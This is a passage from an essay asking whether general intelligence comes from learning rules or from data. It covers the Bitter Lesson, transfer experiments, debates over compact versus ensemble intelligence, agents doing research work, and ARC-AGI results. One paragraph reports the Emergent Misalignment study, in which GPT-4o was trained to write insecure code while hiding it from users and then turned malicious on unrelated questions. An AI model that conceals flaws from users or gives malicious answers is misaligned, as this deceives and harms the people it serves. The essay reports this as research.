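On the inference view, an innate module is a strong prior supplied by evolution, and a general learner is one with weaker priors. A strong prior is most valuable when experience is scarce or dangerous. Suppose one infant starts with a probability of 0.9 that face-like patterns belong to things that respond to her, and another starts with 0.01. If what happens in each encounter with a face is three times as likely when the idea is true as when it is false, seven encounters raise the second infant's probability to 0.96. An infant might have seven encounters in a morning, so the innate belief would save her very little time, provided that she can already pick out the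 pattern. A foal that needed seven encounters with wolves to learn to run would not survive them. Natural selection should therefore favour an innate ability to run much more strongly than innate knowledge of faces, which is roughly the pattern the evidence suggests.

In Arcaro and Livingstone's account, the prior consists of maps, connections and a tendency to look at certain things, so it need not include beliefs about faces. All three are inductive biases, and the tendency to look also affects what data the infant receives.

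These experiments also do not show that the cortex's learning rule is Bayesian. A rule that only strengthened connections between cells that are active together could also produce a map of angles or a face area, without tracking probabilities. Cannell's description of the rule as approximate Bayesian inference needs separate support, such as the experiments on how people combine sight and touch. A general learning rule would not be enough to explain human intelligence either, since ferrets, monkeys and presumably chimpanzees have a cortex that learns in much the same way.

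## Are deep learning and search general methods or ways of building narrow skills?

Deep learning and search are general methods, but the skills they produce range from very narrow to very broad. The same few procedures work on language, games, proteins and weather, wherever there is enough data or a reliable test of success. A network trained on chess can only play chess, while a language model can do thousands of things, some much better than others.

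The learning rule, the trained model and the individual skill can each be general. A school is a rough comparison. Its teaching method, practice with correction, might produce both good pianists and good surgeons. One pupil might learn both the piano and surgery, and something she learned at the piano, such as how to notice her own mistakes, might help her in the operating theatre. But a school with a very general method could still produce people who can each do only one job.

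### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), made the best-known case for general methods in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, methods that could use more computation had beaten methods built on human expertise. He thought only search and learning seemed able to use any amount of computation. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 mainly by searching deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

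Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, when computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the price halves every two years. After ten years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation. A program that follows a fixed list of expert rules gains almost nothing from this. If looking one move further ahead multiplies a chess program's work by six, the extra computation lets it search about two moves deeper. That is a small gain for ten years, which is one reason to combine search with learning, as AlphaGo Zero did. Sutton says that building in expertise helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in ideas hinder further progress.

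This history is evidence that the learning rule and search are general methods. It is much weaker evidence that trained models are general, since Deep Blue could not recognise speech. Sutton's examples also come from fields with either a clear score or plenty of recordings to learn from.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had only applied their ingenuity elsewhere. He pointed out that image networks worked because their designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. People had also chosen and labelled the training pictures. Transformers have since worked without that built-in assumption, which supports Sutton. But people still decide what goes into the training data, so Brooks was right about the data.

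### How much of each system was built for its subject?

The methods Sutton recommended now cover very different subjects, but engineers built different amounts of specialist knowledge into the best-known systems.

| System | General part | Part made for the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go) | One design of network, self-play and tree search | The rules of each game and a way of encoding the board |
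| AlphaFold 2 (proteins) | A deep network trained by gradient descent | Comparison with related proteins, and layers designed for three-dimensional geometry |
| GraphCast (weather) | A deep network trained by gradient descent | A mesh around the globe, and decades of past weather reconstructed with the help of physics |
| Language models | A transformer trained to predict the next token | A way of dividing text into tokens, and later training on human judgements and exercises |

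Of the three systems, AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, needed the least domain expertise. AlphaFold 2 needed the most, and a generic network given the same protein data would probably have done much worse. GraphCast is harder to classify because the expertise went into its training data. Its network contains no equations for the atmosphere, but meteorologists had used such equations to fill the gaps between the observations it learned from.

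Later versions have tended to need less special design, as Sutton would predict. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped much of its predecessor's built-in geometry but covered DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins.

Of these trained models, only the language models are general. AlphaZero's engineers trained a separate network for each of its three games, and the one that mastered Go couldn't play chess. A general learning rule had produced three narrow networks. People who cite AlphaFold as proof that specialists win and people who cite it as proof that deep learning is general may both be right, because the first group is talking about the trained model and the second about the method used to train it.

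### Reusing a language model on pictures and sound

A trained model is more clearly general if it helps with data unlike its training data. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Kevin Lu and colleagues took GPT-2, which had learned only from text, and froze nearly all its parameters. They retrained about 0.1 per cent of them, mostly where data enter and leave the network, for new tasks such as classifying small photographs and recognising types of protein. On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, where guessing would get 10 per cent right, the model scored about 72 per cent. A transformer trained from scratch on the photographs scored about 70 per cent, and a frozen network with random parameters about 62 per cent, so training on text added only about 10 percentage points.

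Later that year, Rothermel and colleagues found that the frozen model had appeared to match other methods because the learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes, had not been tuned properly. With proper tuning, a language model matched or beat training from scratch on every task they tried, but only when they retrained all its parameters. Experience of text therefore gives a useful starting point for other data, but not the ready-made engine for any kind of computation that the original paper's title suggested.

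In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested whether the language model Chinchilla could transfer to pictures and recorded speech without retraining. They converted the data into characters and had Chinchilla predict each character from the ones before it. A predictor can compress a file by giving short codes to the symbols it expects, and with an ideal code the compressed length in bits equals the predictor's total log loss.

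| Compressed size, as a share of the original | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, trained mainly on text | 43.4% | 16.4% |
| PNG, a format made for pictures | 58.5% | |
| FLAC, a format made for sound | | 30.3% |

Chinchilla needed about 3.5 bits for each 8-bit byte of the pictures and 1.3 for each byte of speech. It had to pick up the regularities of each picture from the part it had already seen, which is in-context learning in an unfamiliar domain. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the same files larger, so transformers do not automatically gain this ability from training on text.

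There are two reasons for caution. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the data, so using it for compression would not save space. Neighbouring pixels and sound samples also tend to be similar, so a model can compress both quite well by learning that each value will be close to the last. The experiment shows that a trained model can have a general skill at finding local patterns, but recognising what a picture shows would require more than that.

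### Does practice at mathematics improve anything else?

Developers now improve language models largely by having them practise mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If the skills this builds are general, the models should get better at other tasks too.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that had been further trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other subjects. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general abilities, while copies trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded their own attempts when the answers were correct, generalised well to other subjects. Imitation also changed the models' internal workings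 much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why the imitating copies lost more of their abilities.

Whether training transfers depends on the subject as well as the method. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they practised in a different field, but they made real progress at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables only by practising those tasks. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, and the other three are rarer. This suggests that practice in one field partly brings out abilities a model already has in another, and does less to create abilities it lacks.

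Narrow training can also have broad effects that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The retrained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code. Copies trained on secure code did not. If language models consisted of separate modules, training on bad code should not have affected the model's advice about marriage. The training must have changed something that affects behaviour across many subjects, although it was a disposition and not a skill.

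Together, these experiments count against both the idea that trained models consist of isolated skills and the idea that one good reasoning skill, once learned, applies everywhere.

### One optimiser or many?

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod names the two extremes. The compact hypothesis is that efficient problem-solving methods exist that work across real-world domains and are not assembled from narrower ones. The ensemble hypothesis is that a general intelligence is good at many things because it selects, combines or creates many narrow problem-solvers.

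The hypotheses make different predictions about progress. If intelligence is compact, a better method of prediction should improve forecasts of both the weather and the price of wheat. If it is an ensemble, someone who learns to forecast the weather still has to learn to forecast the price of wheat separately.

DragonGod leans towards the ensemble, mainly because of the human brain. People have separate circuits for faces and objects, and frequent practice at chess, the piano or typing seems to build dedicated circuits for those skills. But the monkeys raised without seeing faces suggest that one learning rule can build many specialised areas, so these circuits are only weak evidence against a single rule.

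Another of DragonGod's arguments starts from the no free lunch theorem. The more exploitable structure the world has, the more likely it is that a single compact method will work well. Since human intelligence looks like an ensemble, perhaps the world has less of this structure than optimists assume. A commenter objects that having a lot of structure is different from having the same structure everywhere. Searching for the highest ground in two landscapes illustrates the difference. One is a broad hill with a rough surface, where the simple rule "go towards the middle" does about as well as anything can. The other is a plain with a hundred tall, thin towers, where a searcher can do extremely well but only by learning the position of each tower. The world could be like the plain, full of exploitable patterns that differ from one subject to the next.

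The same commenter proposes a third possibility, a general way of learning problem-solvers for particular domains. DragonGod replies that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe this, because a fixed collection of skills could never cover the variety of real problems. With this concession, the two hypotheses differ much less, since a general process that creates narrow skills on demand uses a compact learning rule to produce an ensemble. Deep learning fits that description well, as the same rule trained AlphaZero's three networks.

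DragonGod expects a better learning process to help such a system learn each new subject faster, but not to make it more accurate at the subjects it already knows. The essay concludes that strongly superhuman intelligence might arrive very slowly in an ensemble world, or never be worth its cost, because every subject needs a separate investment. Another commenter asks why an AI could not learn all the subjects in parallel. This is a strong objection for software, because a skill built once can be shared by every user, whereas each new surgeon has to go through medical school. If a skill costs $10 million to build and a million people use the model, it costs $10 per person. An AI that had to learn each subject separately could still become superhuman at most of them.

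### Is there a threshold?

Thane Ruthenis defends something close to the compact hypothesis in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), and adds that general intelligence is all or nothing. The argument begins with two analogies. The first is the ability to run any program, which has a sharp threshold: a system either has it or doesn't, and one that falls just short is much less capable. The second is reasoning from limited information, which has only one correct form because the rules of probability follow from a few simple requirements that any good reasoning must meet.

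Ruthenis then argues that general intelligence is like this. An agent is always smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with simplified concepts. A market follows different rules from a trader, and a ball follows different rules from its atoms. Nobody can know in advance what the next useful concept will be like, so the agent must be able to model anything and use a new concept at once. If you had forgotten noughts and crosses, and someone told you the rules and left you alone for an hour, you would soon see that the centre square is valuable without playing a game. On this account, the general ability is a method of planning that can work with any concept the mind constructs.

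According to Ruthenis, the language models of 2023 lacked this ability. If a prompt defined the nonsense word "vulpnftj" as −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, a model could answer 2, but only by putting the new name into a slot that training had prepared for names. A model with a large enough tree of such slots, for solving equations, imitating authors and so on, could look generally intelligent while adapting only in ways set by its training.

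A critic in the comments accepts the analogy with computers but uses it as a counterargument. The critic says the threshold for running any program is extremely low, and crossing it doesn't help much without a way to find good programs. The same may be true of minds, and the neural networks of 1995 may already have crossed any threshold there is. The critic adds that people once thought logic, planning, language and art each needed a core of general intelligence, but engineers got machines to do each of them without finding such a core.

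They also disagree about animals. Ruthenis points out that people can work out how any animal solves its problems, while no animal can do the same for people. Ruthenis argues that without a general ability, we should expect some octopus behaviour to be permanently beyond us. The critic answers that animals and the universe did baffle people at first, and that understanding built up gradually because language and culture let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned. Other animals may learn and plan in much the same way as humans but have far less to work with. Ruthenis replies that language and culture are impossible without the general ability, so the two explanations amount to the same thing. The critic thinks it is simpler not to assume a hidden extra ability, and that seems right unless someone finds independent evidence for one.

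The AI proofs of 2026 test the threshold fairly directly. Ruthenis wrote that general intelligence cannot specialise, so a system able to invent a new field of mathematics would have the machinery for everything else, including engineering and deception. The essay also called language models' ideas "stale" and noted that the models had made no scientific breakthroughs. Language models have now made many, including a code that surprised specialists in its field. Yet the abilities of AI agents remain very uneven, as OpenAI's own figures show.

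A defender could say that the proofs combined existing ideas and did not start a new field, so models have yet to cross the threshold. Or the defender could say that models have crossed it, but the general part of the system is still weak. This second answer is consistent with the essay's claim that a weak general intelligence would be hard to tell from a very large collection of learned skills. With both answers available, almost any performance fits the theory. The critic's view better predicted what happened, which is that impressive abilities arrived one after another, with no single jump that brought the rest.

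### What agents can do for AI researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how well AI agents do the work of the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

| Work | Period | Share completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
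| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| The same | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| The same | October | 35% |

The gap between 79 and 25 per cent is evidence about the skills of trained models. It doesn't show a flaw in the learning rule, which may well produce a model that is good at both kinds of work. It also doesn't prove that the agents have separate skills for each task, because one kind of work may just be harder. Even a general engineer might find it easier to watch a dashboard than to write fast code for thousands of processors. To test whether the skills are separate, researchers would need to train agents on one kind of work and see whether they improved at the other.

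The rise from March to October fits general improvement better than narrow improvement, because the tasks in each band were varied. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Success would rise without any change in ability if they learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, while the figures would understate progress if they began assigning more ambitious tasks.

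Agents do much better on benchmarks than these figures suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that agents can complete 80 per cent of the time on benchmarks and at work inside AI companies. The estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure from inside Google. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a clear finish, whereas a task at work may depend on a decision someone made in a meeting last month. The comparison relies on several conversions between different measures, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the conversions alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

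### Work that nobody can check quickly

The usual explanation for this unevenness is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt and search needs a test for each candidate. Suppose a model needs 10,000 marked attempts to get noticeably better at something. If a program can mark a piece of code in one second, the marking takes less than three hours. If testing a research idea takes three months, 10,000 attempts would take 2,500 years, or 25 years with a hundred projects running at once. The methods can be applied to both tasks, but they are almost useless in practice for research ideas that take this long to test.

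Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They had agents built on leading models carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar contrast. For its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff did not consider a single one useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile,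 on METR's original measure, the length of task that models can complete had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that being worse at something is different from failing to improve at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them. Tasks also vary in how easy they are to check, so the standard methods should still work on the harder ones, only more slowly. He concedes that judgement about research, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

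His distinction matters because the rejected papers and useless evaluations show a gap at only one moment. Showing that the gap is growing would require giving the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. The mathematics experiments only partly support Todd's claim about transfer, because skills carried over well to some subjects and poorly to others, and all those subjects had answers that a computer could check.

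OpenAI's figures don't fit the usual explanation neatly either. A computer can test whether code for serving a model runs, gives the right output and is fast enough. Deciding whether something odd in a training run is a real problem takes more judgement, yet the agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing serving code. Checkable answers help a model learn, but a task's difficulty, the context it needs and how often similar tasks appeared in training must also matter.

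### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robotics tests whether deep learning's success depends on the huge supply of text and pictures on the internet, because there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controlled a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data, though it often made mistakes.

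Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing household tasks. In the main phase of training, more than 97 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. The model did much worse when the researchers removed the data from other robots. Web data helped especially with kinds of object the robot had not handled before.

This is good evidence of transfer in the trained model, because experience with one machine improved its control of another. It is also evidence that the learning rule is general, since the model began as a network trained on pictures and text. But the skill was limited to a small set of household jobs, and the company had to collect data in about a hundred homes to achieve it. A person who can tidy one kitchen can generally tidy another, and can also learn an unrelated job, such as changing a tyre, by being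 shown how.

### Who builds the next skill?

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes how developers fill such gaps. Training on the public web made language models far more general than earlier programs, which could only do a single task such as predicting house prices or playing Go. Once developers had used nearly all of the open web, progress took more work. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a specialised part of medicine, they find or generate a lot of data on it, remove the poor and duplicate text, and paraphrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng calls this progress "piecemeal", though he expects it to continue rapidly.

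Developers remove weaknesses of the kind he mentions, such as using simple websites unreliably, within a year or two. The process he describes matters more for the question of generality. The same learning rule works on each new subject, but people choose the subject, collect the data and decide what counts as success. The general process that creates narrow skills therefore currently consists of deep learning together with the engineers who direct it.

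Present models are uneven partly because developers have worked on some skills more than others. Programming gets more attention than most subjects because it is valuable, easy to check and useful to the developers themselves. It is therefore risky to infer that a skill is beyond the method because a model performs poorly, since perhaps nobody has built the training exercises for it yet, and equally risky to assume that a model that performs well would have done so without such exercises.

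AI could take over this work too, and agents already write much of the code for it. But a central part of the job is designing good tests for new abilities, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed. Those evaluations were meant to measure models, not train them, but both tasks require deciding what counts as success. If models learn to do this well, a single system could find gaps in its abilities, build exercises to fill them and train on those exercises. It would still acquire its skills one at a time, as the ensemble hypothesis says, but people would no longer need to choose them.

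## Does generality come from the learner or from its experience?

Generality comes from both. No learner can reach conclusions that its data don't support, and the same data teach some learners far more than others. People who think about general intelligence still tend to stress one side, as two informal formulas bring out:

general intelligence = general learning algorithm + data

general intelligence = learning algorithm + general data

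If generality comes from the learner, a good enough learner becomes competent at almost anything from whatever data it is given. If it comes from experience, a fairly ordinary learner becomes general because its data cover so much. In that case, the engineers who decide what language models are trained on are supplying much of the models' generality.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, defends the view that generality comes from the learner. His essay "The Power of Intelligence" (2007) credits the human brain with everything humans have achieved, up to the Moon landing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known case for experience as the source in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers whose expedition ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern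 called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but without following the full method of preparation, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had normal human brains and a strong reason to think hard, but they lacked knowledge that other people had built up over many generations.

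### Toddlers and apes

If human generality came from better all-purpose reasoning, we might expect even young children to beat apes at every kind of problem. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same set of problems to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social problems, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children got about 74 per cent right and both kinds of ape only about 35 per cent. In one task, an adult showed how to pop open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children copied the adult, while the apes tended to bite the tube.

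Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children start with a special talent for learning from others, and that their other abilities later develop from it. The result fits that idea well, but it has other explanations. Humans ran all the tests, so the apes had to read the behaviour of another species. The children had already spent two years among people who talked to them. And a toddler's brain is far from mature, so an advantage in general reasoning could appear later.

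Some writers go further and argue that a human brain is no more general than a chimpanzee's. They say humans are easier to teach because they imitate much more, and that a chimpanzee could in principle learn to write English, but nobody has found a way to train one. They point out that a chimpanzee has tens of trillions of connections between its brain cells, far more than the number of parameters in language models that write well. But having room to store a skill does not mean a brain can learn it. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had people raise a chimpanzee, Nim, and teach him sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs in under four years, but his longer strings of signs were mostly repetition. A child of about four uses thousands of words in grammatical sentences.

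Nim's teachers gave him much more human data than other chimpanzees get, but he did not become anything like a human child. That counts against explaining the human lead by experience alone. It is consistent with Henrich's view that genes and culture shaped each other and that people evolved to be good at copying. A strong tendency to imitate is an inductive bias, so it belongs to the learner, but it gives the learner access to a huge supply of other people's experience. The two formulas are therefore less opposed than they look.

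The origin of culture also needs explaining. Those who stress experience reply that culture develops in small steps, and that if Einstein had died as a baby, someone else would have discovered relativity within some years. This is plausible, but it does not show that anyone with Einstein's education could have done it.

### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, an author of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, proposed a way to separate the learner from its experience in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

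intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Chollet expresses generalisation difficulty, priors and experience as shares of the information in a good solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share that the simplest rule fitting the training examples would leave out. Priors are the relevant information the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives.

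Suppose that a full description of how to play a card game well takes 1,000 bits, and that the simplest strategy fitting the practice games contains 600 of them. The generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing, 0.4. One pupil starts with 100 relevant bits and gets 400 more from practice, for a total of 500, or 0.5 of the full description. Another pupil knows similar games, so she starts with 300 and gets 500 more, for a total of 800, or 0.8. If both reach full skill, the first scores 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and the second scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The first pupil is therefore more intelligent on this measure, although both play equally well.

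By this standard, skill alone proves little, because a designer can produce it through built-in knowledge or practice. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, and would also learn from teachers and books. The comparison is a little unfair, since self-play games were so easy to generate that engineers had no reason to use fewer. AlphaGo Zero's network was also far smaller than a language model's, and larger networks usually learn more from each example.

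Chollet defines his quantities by the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and they depend on the choice of programming language, just as Solomonoff induction does. As a practical test, he designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object, so that special preparation helps neither people nor machines much.

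### The results of 2026

Systems took about twenty months to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. The best score in the 2025 competition was 24 per cent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent and that four teams passed 85 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people who are new to the game. To get 100 per cent, the player must finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

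| Model, 2026 | Standard test | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | |

In the spring, models failed in ways that looked like poor inference. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 attempts by two models, both of which scored below 0.5 per cent. They would correctly identify what one action did but misunderstand the game as a whole, or drop a correct hypothesis, or keep a wrong one. By September this had changed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected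 people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

This is the best evidence so far that a trained model can learn something new from little experience. It also weakens LeCun's claim that present models fail at what is really new to them. But the test counts only the actions a model takes in the game, and leaves out the vast amount of text, much of it about games, that the model learned from beforehand. Chollet's definition would count any relevant part of that text as priors. The people in the comparison had also played games before, though they had read far less about them.

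The action count also leaves out computing. Astra's best run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

The gap between the table's two columns comes from memory. In the standard test, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the developer's features, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to the surrounding software, or harness, but the developer's features contain no knowledge of the games. No learner, human or artificial, can infer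 much from experience it has forgotten, and these features let the model use what it has already experienced and worked out.

Other harnesses do supply knowledge, at least about method. Zeng and colleagues had models write a program that modelled each game, test it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent, though they raised the final figure somewhat by replaying weak games at a higher setting and keeping the better result. People had told the model how to investigate, so its efficiency came partly from their priors. By September, Astra was building such tools for itself when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

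*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests ideas about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It learns about the games only in context and through its own files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card.

Networks that start with no general knowledge help show how much general data contribute. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honoured in 2025, trains on one puzzle at a time by looking for the shortest description of it. It solved roughly 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half, and it reached 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a later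 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The winning systems are still far ahead, and broad training probably explains much of their lead. But small networks have improved a great deal without it, so better learning methods matter too.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not think Astra has it. Unlike most jobs, the games are short and have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect.

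### How many words does a child need?

Human and machine learning differ most in how much language each needs. Most estimates put the number of words a child hears by age 13 at under 100 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words, which is at least 270,000 times as many.

LeCun has argued that the comparison should include what children see. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of about 10^14 bytes. Qwen3 was trained on about the same amount of text. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently and grow up just as intelligent as sighted children, so sight can't explain how children manage with trillions fewer words than a language model.

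The models also learn much more than a child does, including law, chemistry and over a hundred languages. Learning grammar alone takes far less text. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition for language models trained on at most 100 million words. Its 2023 winner did about as well on a test of grammar as Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, although the smaller model went through its text many times. So some of the gap exists because the large models know more, and some because their developers had little need to use less text while it was plentiful.

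Evolution could not have supplied the rest of a child's data by storing anything like Qwen3's training text in the genome. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and that text would fill more than 100,000 gigabytes. In the comments on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, a reader uses the genome's small size to ask whether engineers could build the same small package of assumptions into a machine. The essay's author replies that a genome is useless without the complicated machinery that turns it into a body. Another reader adds nine times the genome's size for that machinery and for conditions in the womb, and still gets a total under 10 gigabytes. If these figures are even roughly right, a design that small can produce a much more efficient learner than today's networks, though evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find one.

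### What no learner could infer

Data that are equally probable under two hypotheses can't help even the best learner choose between them. The survey of squirrels and bird feeders is one example, and *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives a simpler one. Its author has three siblings; the first is male and the second is female. Neither a child nor a superintelligence could work out the third sibling's sex from that information.

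The essay is a reply to Yudkowsky, who wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by about one part in a billion, and a webcam can locate an apple to perhaps one part in a thousand, so the frames would barely change the prior odds between the two theories. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was describing an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, and meant only that relativity would be among its hypotheses. That is a fair reading, but it means that relativity is among those hypotheses mostly because of the reasoner's prior rather than the frames.

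The essay calls everything that follows from some data their "maximum inference", and argues that real learners fall far short of it because they lack the computing time, as chess players do. They get further by building on patterns they have already worked out, as a child learns to multiply before learning about powers. The essay concludes that a mind with no knowledge could not be superintelligent, because intelligence consists mainly of such stored patterns.

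One reader objects that AlphaZero, given only the rules, overtook centuries of human chess theory in an afternoon, which seems "neither slow nor ungeneral". The author can reply that the afternoon contained millions of games. Both points are right, because a learner can't skip the intermediate steps, but a fast computer can take them quickly when it doesn't have to wait for events in the real world.

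### Does every skill need practice?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Rich Sutton argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that AI has nearly used up the best human data, and that further progress will need data from agents' own interaction with the world. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by attempting problems and having a computer check the results. They also warn that an agent trained only on human writing inherits human mistakes. One trained on texts from a few thousand years ago might have explained nature by spirits, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. To do better, either agent would have had to make predictions, run experiments and observe the results.

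AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 support them in one respect, because they go well beyond what people had written. But AlphaProof's experience, like AlphaGo Zero's games, came from calculation, and a computer can produce as much of that as anyone will pay for. Medical trials and business decisions produce results much more slowly.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, builds on that difference. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the program. For most jobs, the written record contains only descriptions and advice, so learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that no public archive records, step by step,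 how founders persuade investors to fund a growing company. He takes the uneven abilities of current models as a sign that they become good at whatever they get to practise.

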